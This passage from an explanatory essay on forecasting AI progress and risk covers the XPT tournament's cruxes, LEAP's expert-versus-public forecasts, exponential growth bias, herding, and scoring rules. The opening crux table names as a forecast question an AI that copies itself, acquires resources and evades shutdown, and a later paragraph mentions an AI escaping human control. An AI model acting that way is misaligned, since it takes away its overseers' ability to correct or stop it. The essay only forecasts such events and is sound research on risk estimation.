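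The participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. From about 250 ideas, the organisers chose 33 for forecasts taking about ten minutes and four for forecasts taking about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happened.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
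|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
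| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. The sceptics would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Presumably the sceptics don't trust the reasoning behind those researchers' current views either.

The question about evaluators, which referred to METR by its earlier name, did most to narrow the gap, but only slightly. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, a "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues thought "no" more likely, so they expected the answer to remove about 5% of the disagreement, mainly by lowering the concerned participant's forecast rather than raising the sceptic's.

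The arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Other popular topics, such as whether US growth would average 4% and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested, made no difference to the median participant on either side. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. It has since solved famous ones, but by the participants' own account this should hardly change their views on catastrophe.

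### Which explanations survived

Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation for the disagreement, because the two groups gave similar lists when the organisers asked for the best arguments on each side. Different expectations for the years to 2030 don't explain much of the disagreement either, at least on the questions the participants found.

Longer-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, and that robots would lag behind software. They also doubted that an AI would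 develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

The groups' forecasts were closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median probability of a bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
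| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the separate periods don't add up to 30% because each is a median and may come from a different person. The wider definition matters at least as much as the longer period, which Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times the sceptics' for the wider set of outcomes by the same date.

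These expectations reflected different habits of reasoning. Sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, while the concerned group thought this of survival. Each group multiplied the probabilities of its steps, so sceptics got a low probability of extinction and the concerned group got a low probability of survival. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments, which sceptics distrusted unless real examples supported them.

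Narayanan and Kapoor can find support here, since weeks of work by capable people produced almost no agreement. Some of the forecasts were also unstable. One question asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if two AI disasters occurred, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer among concerned participants was 37%. When they answered again with about an hour to think, the median was 17%, which meant the disasters now lowered their estimate of the risk instead of raising it.

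But people who disagreed about the probability did not always disagree about policy. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

### Deciding without a number

Defenders of these probabilities reply that decisions imply them whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safety programme would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The programme is worth its cost if

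probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which means a probability above 0.1%. A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the programme on cost grounds is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor do something similar when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Stating the probability would at least let other people challenge it.

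This reply is correct but limited, because a decision shows only whether the government's implied probability is above or below 0.1%. The government might also reject the programme for reasons other than cost, such as a right to publish software. And the one-tenth figure may be as hard to defend as the probability itself. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to divert them, whereas AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A "5% risk" might assume great efforts at safety or hardly any. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. New regulation could reduce the risk and still make forecasters more worried, because governments might pass it only after AI had become alarming.

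Another reply is that policymakers can use a range. If every plausible estimate is above 0.1%, the hypothetical programme passes and nobody needs to settle on a number. The XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% are both above 0.1%. The disagreement between them would matter for a measure that made sense only above 2%. But someone has to decide which estimates are plausible, because a range from 1 in 100 billion to 92% rules out almost nothing.

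Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a version of this approach. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. This reader argued that someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

Declining to give a number also tends to favour the status quo, because AI companies keep working while forecasters look for a better method. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend this default by arguing that a liberal state needs a good reason to limit freedom, and that without such a rule anyone could demand restrictions by inventing a frightening enough probability. A supporter of precaution would put the burden of proof on the companies, since they expose everyone else to the danger. Choosing between these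 defaults is a political decision that the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't settle.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and could in theory be overcome. They already accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on these. They ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the combined numbers.

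The smaller disasters that LEAP asked about might eventually supply some of the missing cases. If such a disaster happens by 2050, the median expert and superforecaster see an even chance that it will come by 2035. Researchers could then compare how often AI accidents of different sizes happen, as astronomers do with asteroids. The comparison would be imperfect, because panellists mostly expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Data on power cuts caused by faulty software, for example, might be little help in estimating how likely an AI is to deliberately escape human control.

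The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated in real systems before becoming more concerned. The concerned group would be reassured by several more years of progress without such abilities, or by a convincing solution to alignment. Most of the project's questions will resolve by the end of 2030, which should show whose short-run forecasts were better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much the results should affect trust in the same people's estimates for 2100.

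## Do experts forecast AI better than the public?

On the few questions with known answers, experts have been more accurate than the public, mainly because they expected more progress. Most of the disagreements between the two groups are about the future, so nobody knows yet which group is right about those.

### The same questions in 2025

In LEAP's first three waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The table gives some of the medians that Murphy and colleagues report. The last two rows cover sales of newly approved US drugs and the share of those sales from drugs discovered with AI.

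| Median forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2027 | 7% | 5% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
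| Drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

In mathematics, the gap between expert and public forecasts grows from 4 percentage points for 2025 to 25 for 2030. The public expects just over half as much AI use at work as the experts do, the widest relative gap among the forecasts for 2030 and later.

Murphy and colleagues also compared the groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. But these forecasts come from only 14 questions, asked for several dates and probabilities, so they are weaker evidence of a pattern than 68 independent forecasts would be. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert will have forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen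 member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. For AI use at work, the figure is about 65%.

Superforecasters' predictions don't always fall between those of experts and the public. They expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of trips in 2030, less than the public expected, and AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales in 2040, far more than the experts expected. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of a forecast's quality.

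LEAP's public participants are not typical Americans. Most had already taken part in demanding studies for the Forecasting Research Institute, and they spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts. Murphy and colleagues reweight the sample to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income and party, but reweighting can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

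Careless answers don't seem to explain why the public expects less from AI than experts do. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for some of the public participants. The less accurate participants tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery, self-driving cars and mathematics, and less investment in AI. These correlations were all weak, but excluding the less accurate participants would slightly widen the gap with experts on the first three topics.

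In LEAP, experts' forecasts differed little by field. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. If optimists tend to go into AI, as AI Impacts argued, people at AI companies should expect faster progress than economists do. LEAP found no clear sign of this, although it could have missed a moderate difference because each group was small.

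### The forecasts that can be checked

The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 is the clearest test so far. Epoch AI, reviewing a separate forecasting survey that asked a similar question, gives the best score at the end of that year as 40.7%. By that figure, the median expert forecast was about 10 points too low and the median public forecast about 14. Participants also gave a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the answer. The result fell just inside the experts' median range of 23% to 41%, but above the public's range of 20% to 35%. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss such a range half the time, so one miss is only weak evidence about the public's calibration. Given the mathematical results of 2026, both groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 look much too low, especially the public's.

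LEAP's forecasts of METR's task-length record provide a second, partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed, but was then still below the experts' forecast. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts also did much better than an educated public sample on the XPT's resolved questions, though those questions covered many subjects besides AI.

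On FrontierMath, the experts and the public both forecast too low, but the experts were closer. When AI beats everyone's expectations, whichever group expected more will look better, even if it expected more for bad reasons. Questions about adoption should be a harder test of the experts, because it is quite possible to overestimate adoption. LEAP's forecasts for self-driving cars and drug sales start to resolve only after 2027.

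The question about work hours may be hard to settle even then. LEAP's participants saw a starting figure of 2%, from a study of how much Americans used generative AI at work in late 2024. A later version of that study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% is nine times the original figure but just over four times the new midpoint. Some of them might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the new figure.

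### Doubling and straight lines

One explanation for low forecasts is that people are bad at imagining repeated doubling. Given a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, most people would probably take the billion, but the penny grows to about $184 quadrillion. Nathan Meikle, who studies human judgment at a business school, uses this example in the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), which misstates the total as "more than 184 billion dollars", a million times too small.

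People tend to project exponential growth as a straight line, an error that psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, notes that studies have found the bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. AI experts may therefore have it too.

Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a COVID-19 experiment in which more than 80% of the participants asked to estimate case numbers thought other people would guess too low, then guessed too low themselves. Describing the growth by its doubling time instead of a daily percentage reduced the error. One LEAP expert wrote that "People fundamentally don't think in exponentials", which is probably true, but the expert may have the same bias.

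One panellist's calculation about self-driving taxis illustrates how much the bias matters for AI. Waymo had about 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 by 2026. If the fleet kept multiplying by about 2.3 a year, it would reach 104,000 cars by the end of 2030 and provide about 18% of US ride-hailing trips. If it grew by 2,000 cars a year instead, it would reach 11,500 and provide about 2%. The public's median forecast was 12%, which is closer to 18% than to 2%.

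Another panellist did expect linear growth, arguing that Waymo has to adapt its system to each new city and sometimes to individual junctions. That forecast may turn out to be wrong, but it isn't an example of exponential growth bias, which means underestimating how large something will get if it keeps multiplying. The panellist had a reason to think the fleet wouldn't keep multiplying.

The FrontierMath forecasts are a better test because the outcome is known. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches about 34% at the end of 2025. The median forecasts were lower, at 31% for experts and 27% for the public, so the typical participant in each group must have expected progress to slow. Exponential growth bias could explain only the gap between the line's 34% and the actual result of 40.7%.

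The METR forecasts allow a similar check. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The third column below shows when each group's forecast for the end of 2026 would reach eight hours if extended in a straight line.

| | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, by a straight line | Eight hours, median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | mid-2028 | 2028 |
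| Experts | 3.4 hours | autumn 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | spring 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answers fit a straight line almost perfectly, which is what the bias predicts. The experts' and the public's dates are later than a straight line implies, and the public's is about eight years later. Those two groups seem to have expected progress to slow, unless they were simply choosing distant round-sounding dates. (The medians in each row may also come from different people, so no individual need have held both views.)

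The public's forecasts for drug discovery look more like the textbook bias. The public expected a larger share of sales than the experts did for 2027, but a smaller share for 2040. Its forecast grows sixfold over those 13 years, while the experts' grows almost sixteenfold. Underestimating compounding would produce this pattern, but so would expecting regulators to hold the new drugs back.

Commentators often blame low AI forecasts in general on poor intuition about exponential growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls repeated underestimates of AI "exponential blindness". Its example is a paper by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who argued that the length of tasks AI could do was following an S-curve and would soon level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that beat the predicted plateau on the same day. The forecast did badly,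 but the researchers had considered exponential growth and rejected it, so better intuition about doubling would not have corrected their error.

### Unwelcome conclusions

Some people may understand where a growth rate leads but refuse to accept it. Meikle and Bonner, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, studied both this refusal and the failure to understand in two experiments with several hundred Americans. They asked participants to imagine how people and AI might interact decades from now. For example, they asked how positive participants felt about a world twenty years ahead in which AI equals humans in intelligence.

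Meikle and Bonner conclude that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate what AI will be able to do. They also found that people rejected the unpleasant implications of fast technological progress, even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves. Meikle attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true, especially when the facts are ambiguous. On this account, most people conclude that AI won't be smarter than humans because they don't want it to be.

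The second finding is more interesting because it doesn't depend on knowing how fast AI will actually improve. Suppose someone says that AI has an eighth of human ability on some scale and that its ability doubles every two years. Those figures imply that AI will match humans in six years. If the same person says this won't happen within twenty years, their answers conflict.

A conflict of this kind may have a cause other than wishful thinking. The person may doubt that the growth will last, or think a powerful enough computer would still lack something people have. Comparing a welcome conclusion with an unwelcome one would help separate these doubts from wishful thinking. If people accept that a growth rate will give them cheap cancer drugs by 2035 but deny that the same rate will give them a superhuman rival, doubts about growth can't explain the difference.

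LEAP offers only mixed support for the idea that people expect less progress in AI because they dislike its likely consequences. In spring 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts, and the public also expected less progress. But superforecasters were the most positive group, at nearly 70%, even though in 2025 they had mostly expected slightly less progress than the experts. People who fear transformative AI can also expect it to arrive early, as the AI 2027 team does.

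### Benefits and risks

Liking or disliking AI could distort estimates of risk as well as dates. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something by how one feels about it, so that things that seem beneficial also seem less risky. In reality, benefit and risk often rise together. An AI that can run a power grid saves more labour than one that writes emails, but it can also do more damage.

In the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, the public thought a serious AI accident by 2050 much less likely than experts and superforecasters did, even though the public has the lowest opinion of AI's effects. If the heuristic explained the differences between these groups, the public would see the most danger in AI.

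The finding that experts expect both more benefits and more accidents from AI than the public does doesn't refute the affect heuristic, which describes how a person's feelings shape their judgments of both benefit and risk. Experts may expect more of both because they expect more AI, and within each group the people who like AI most may still see the least risk. An experiment could test the heuristic more directly by telling a random half of participants about a new benefit of AI and nothing about its dangers. If that half then lowered its estimates of the danger, feelings would be a likely reason.

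Experts' opinions also vary with the question, which suggests that they aren't just expressing a general feeling about AI. About 73% of experts expect AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68% expect it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public is much less optimistic about problem-solving, at 49%, and about as pessimistic about relationships, at 67%.

### What forecasters think others expect

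People also base their forecasts partly on what they hear from others, and they can be wrong about what others think. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers and the public misjudged each other's timelines for AI with subjective experience. In LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, participants predicted how the panel would vote at the end of 2030. On average, the public expected 26% of the panel to choose "rapid", the experts 23% and the superforecasters 14%. This was one of the few questions on which the public gave a higher figure than the experts. Members of the public may have thought the panel would be more impressed by AI than they were themselves, although some probably gave their own view instead of predicting the panel's.

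Forecasters herd when they move their forecasts towards what others seem to think, beyond what their evidence justifies. Mistakes about other people's views can keep herding going. Suppose everyone in a laboratory privately expects AGI in 2045 but believes the others expect it in 2035. To avoid looking out of touch, each says 2040. They all hear their colleagues say 2040, which seems to confirm that the others expect AGI sooner than they do, so nobody finds out that they all expect it in 2045.

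LEAP panellists may have herded when answering a repeated question about AI's impact by 2040. Murphy and colleagues published the first answers in November 2025, so panellists could read them before they answered again in spring 2026. By then, the gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster had narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 levels on the Technological Richter Scale. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome had risen from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, "technology of the century" had replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

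Both groups had also watched nine months of AI progress, and people who learn from the same events tend to agree more. If the groups had only been herding towards each other, the experts' average should have fallen towards the superforecasters' lower one. It rose instead, which the news about AI explains.

The experts also disagreed widely. In 2025, differences between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. Strong herding across the whole panel should have produced a narrower range. LEAP's prizes might even encourage experts to depart from the consensus, since Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can reward extreme forecasts. Herding could still occur within smaller groups, if people who work together copy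 one another while the groups continue to disagree.

So herding is plausible, but these results don't demonstrate it. LEAP could test for it by showing the panel's median to a random half of participants before they answer. If their forecasts were closer to the median than the other half's, seeing the median would have to be the cause. Seeing it might well make each person more accurate, because a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. But the panel as a whole would provide much less information if its 339 members copied one another.

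## Can a forecast's accuracy be judged before the event?

Nobody can yet compare a forecast of AGI with the outcome, so researchers have looked for ways to assess such forecasts sooner. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) polled a small group of specialists on what the field should study first, and the specialists put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the top priorities. Researchers can check a forecaster's record on short-range questions, how closely the forecaster agrees with other good forecasters, whether answers to related questions are consistent, and how the forecasts change over time. Each of these checks can expose some kinds of error, but none makes it easy to find a bias that all the forecasters share.

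### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule converts a probability and an outcome into a number. Write p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

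Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's reported probability, p, affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals the probability she believes, q. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). It is also smallest when p equals q, the only point where its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero. Other rules that look reasonable don't favor reporting one's actual belief. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, o, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

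The XPT question about the Mathematical Olympiad shows how the rules work. AI did reach gold-medal standard by July 2025, so o is 1.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| For comparison, 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both forecasts score badly, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores worse than the experts' 8.6%. If AI had missed the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored better, but only by 0.007 on the Brier scale. Over a large set of similar questions, forecasting 2.3% each time would score better than forecasting 8.6% if fewer than about one in 18 of the events happened. The Olympiad result therefore favours the experts but does not show that 8.6% was a good estimate.

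A date forecast is a probability curve, which a scorer can split into yes-or-no questions. Suppose AGI arrives in 2034 and two forecasters had given these probabilities.

| AGI by the end of | Outcome | Early forecaster | Brier score | Late forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.003 |
| 2035 | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2040 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.49 |
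| **Average** | | | **0.13** | | **0.43** |

The early forecaster is far more accurate overall, but the late forecaster would have scored better at the end of 2030. Until AGI arrives, the outcome at every check is "no", so whoever gave the later dates always has the better running score.

Forecasters usually give percentiles for quantities such as benchmark scores. One proper scoring rule for the 90th percentile gives a penalty of 0.9 for each point the result is above the forecast and 0.1 for each point it is below. A forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by giving the number she thinks the result has a 10% chance of exceeding.

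Squaring an error removes its sign, so a Brier score can't show whether someone's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. A scorer has to average p − o, the forecast probability minus the outcome, over many questions to find that out.

Even a proper scoring rule can't encourage honesty about extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to that of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm can't pay the adviser, so the adviser's most profitable answer is zero, whatever the risk.

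### Baselines and linked questions

A score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can look perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to coin flips, or be right every time by predicting only the obvious. Scorers therefore compare forecasters with a baseline, a simple rule that takes no skill to follow, such as predicting that nothing will change, that the trend will continue, or that events will happen at their base rate. By this standard, the individual forecasters in the XPT showed no skill overall on the resolved questions.

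The number of questions can mislead too. If n questions have equally variable errors, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average error is as uncertain as it would be with only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. Twenty AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two questions. Adding more hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is two here. A correlation this high is plausible for benchmarks that all depend on how fast language models improve. A forecaster who beats the baseline on twenty of them may have made one good guess.

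### Does a good short-run record last?

If accurate short-range forecasters were also accurate over decades, governments could identify them now and trust their dates for AGI. Muehlhauser looked for evidence in past exercises that had forecast at least ten years ahead, and found very little he could use. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and the exercises seldom allowed a comparison with a baseline. As far as he could tell, the people who ran even the best-known exercises never checked them afterwards. The superforecasters' record didn't supply the missing evidence, since most of the questions in the tournament that made them known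 ran for one to six months.

Better evidence came later from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists.

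| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always answering the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: always answering 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
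| Borders: always answering the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: always answering 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts had half the error of the base-rate rule, even though that rule used the true frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists had given an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists had given 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over generalists. On average, the forecasters overestimated the probability of nuclear proliferation by about two percentage points and underestimated that of border changes by about two points.

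These results show that people can forecast some political outcomes 25 years ahead, but they are weak evidence that forecasters who are more accurate early on stay more accurate. All the nuclear "yes" outcomes come from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The questions were also cumulative. Pakistan's tests in 1998 settled the 1997 forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years at once, so a forecaster who was right about Pakistan at five years was automatically right at 25. AI also changes faster than the subjects Tetlock and colleagues chose, which were slow-moving to give the forecasters a fair chance.

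The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show why forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to judge. The nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% within ten years, compared with 13% from the generalists, and scored better because no war happened. Had there been a war, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73. The good score doesn't show that 5% was right, because we observed only one outcome. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 0.95²⁵, or 28%.

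Knowing who had forecast well was also of little use for judging longer-term forecasts. On average, specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40%, and generalists put it at 42%. The XPT's short-run accuracy scores have so far been just as unhelpful for judging AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the questions that resolve in 2030 to test whether accuracy over two or three years predicts accuracy over five to eight, though many AGI forecasts have much longer horizons.

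### Scoring forecasters against one another

When the outcome is decades away, an organiser can score people by comparing their answers with other people's. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of doing this. The simplest rewards people for giving the same answer, which encourages them to say what they think most people would say. In Lehmann's example, two players earn a reward if they give a photograph the same label. A player who recognises the animal as an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

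Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a version meant to reduce this problem. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and reason well should expect its median to be near the truth, so her best guess at the median is her own best estimate. Large teams make it safer to use unusual information. If each of the 50 members of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

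Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can produce stable results other than honest forecasts. For example, if three people must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree, they could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster will always do the research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer.

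The method also depends on what forecasters think of one another. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with weight a and about the prize with weight b, and squared error measures both. Her best answer is

(a × own estimate + b × expected median) ÷ (a + b)

If a forecaster expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other team will say 2050, and the prize for matching that answer matters to her three times as much as telling the truth, she should answer mid-2047. In a survey after a trial of the method described below, 7 of the 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

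Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. A random third could win $100 for being close to the actual results, and another third for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the lottery group's average. More negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

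| Way to win the prize | Error of the middle forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Trying to match the superforecasters worked as well as trying to match reality for the middle forecast, and slightly less well across all five percentiles. The five-percentile measure is poor, though, because it adds up the squared distances between the result and each percentile. A forecaster who gives an honest wide range can therefore expect a worse score than one who repeats a single best guess five times.

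The experiment shows that people make an effort when their reward depends on matching good forecasters, but not that the method works without a known outcome. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel rather than a group like themselves, and that the panel could win prizes for matching the real results. In a forecast of AGI, neither group's rewards would depend on real results. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet.

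A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that a team can predict its peers' forecasts well and still be badly wrong about the outcome. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how much each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would reduce the number. The teams agreed closely about which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Both errors came from one pandemic, so they don't prove a general tendency toward optimism.

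In the equation for bias and scatter, subtracting one team's answer from the other's removes both the truth and any bias the teams share, leaving only their random errors. Reciprocal scoring can therefore detect scatter but not shared bias.

In AI forecasting, this method could have penalised the more accurate forecasters. Suppose the reference for the Olympiad question had been a team whose median forecast was 2.3%. A forecaster who said 50% would have received a penalty of (0.50 − 0.023)², or 0.23, and one who said 2% would have received almost none. Against the actual outcome, the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.96, where lower is better.

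Later designs try to make the reference forecaster better informed. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people forecast in turn, with some chance of the market closing after each forecast. Nearly everyone's payment then depends on how close they were to the final forecast, made by someone who had seen all the earlier ones. This gives people a better reason to reveal what they know, because later forecasters can learn from it. But if everybody thinks AI progress will be slow, the final forecaster probably does too. LEAP's question about how its panel will vote in 2030 has a stronger reference, because the panellists will have seen what happened by then.

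### Do the answers fit together?

Probabilities for related events have to obey certain rules, and anyone can check them without waiting. The conjunction fallacy breaks one of them. Another is that the chance of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035. A forecast for a long period should also fit the forecasts for the shorter periods within it. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, then

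chance of at least one event in T periods = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. People who forget to accumulate the risk may still estimate 1%, and people who add the yearly risks together get 100%.

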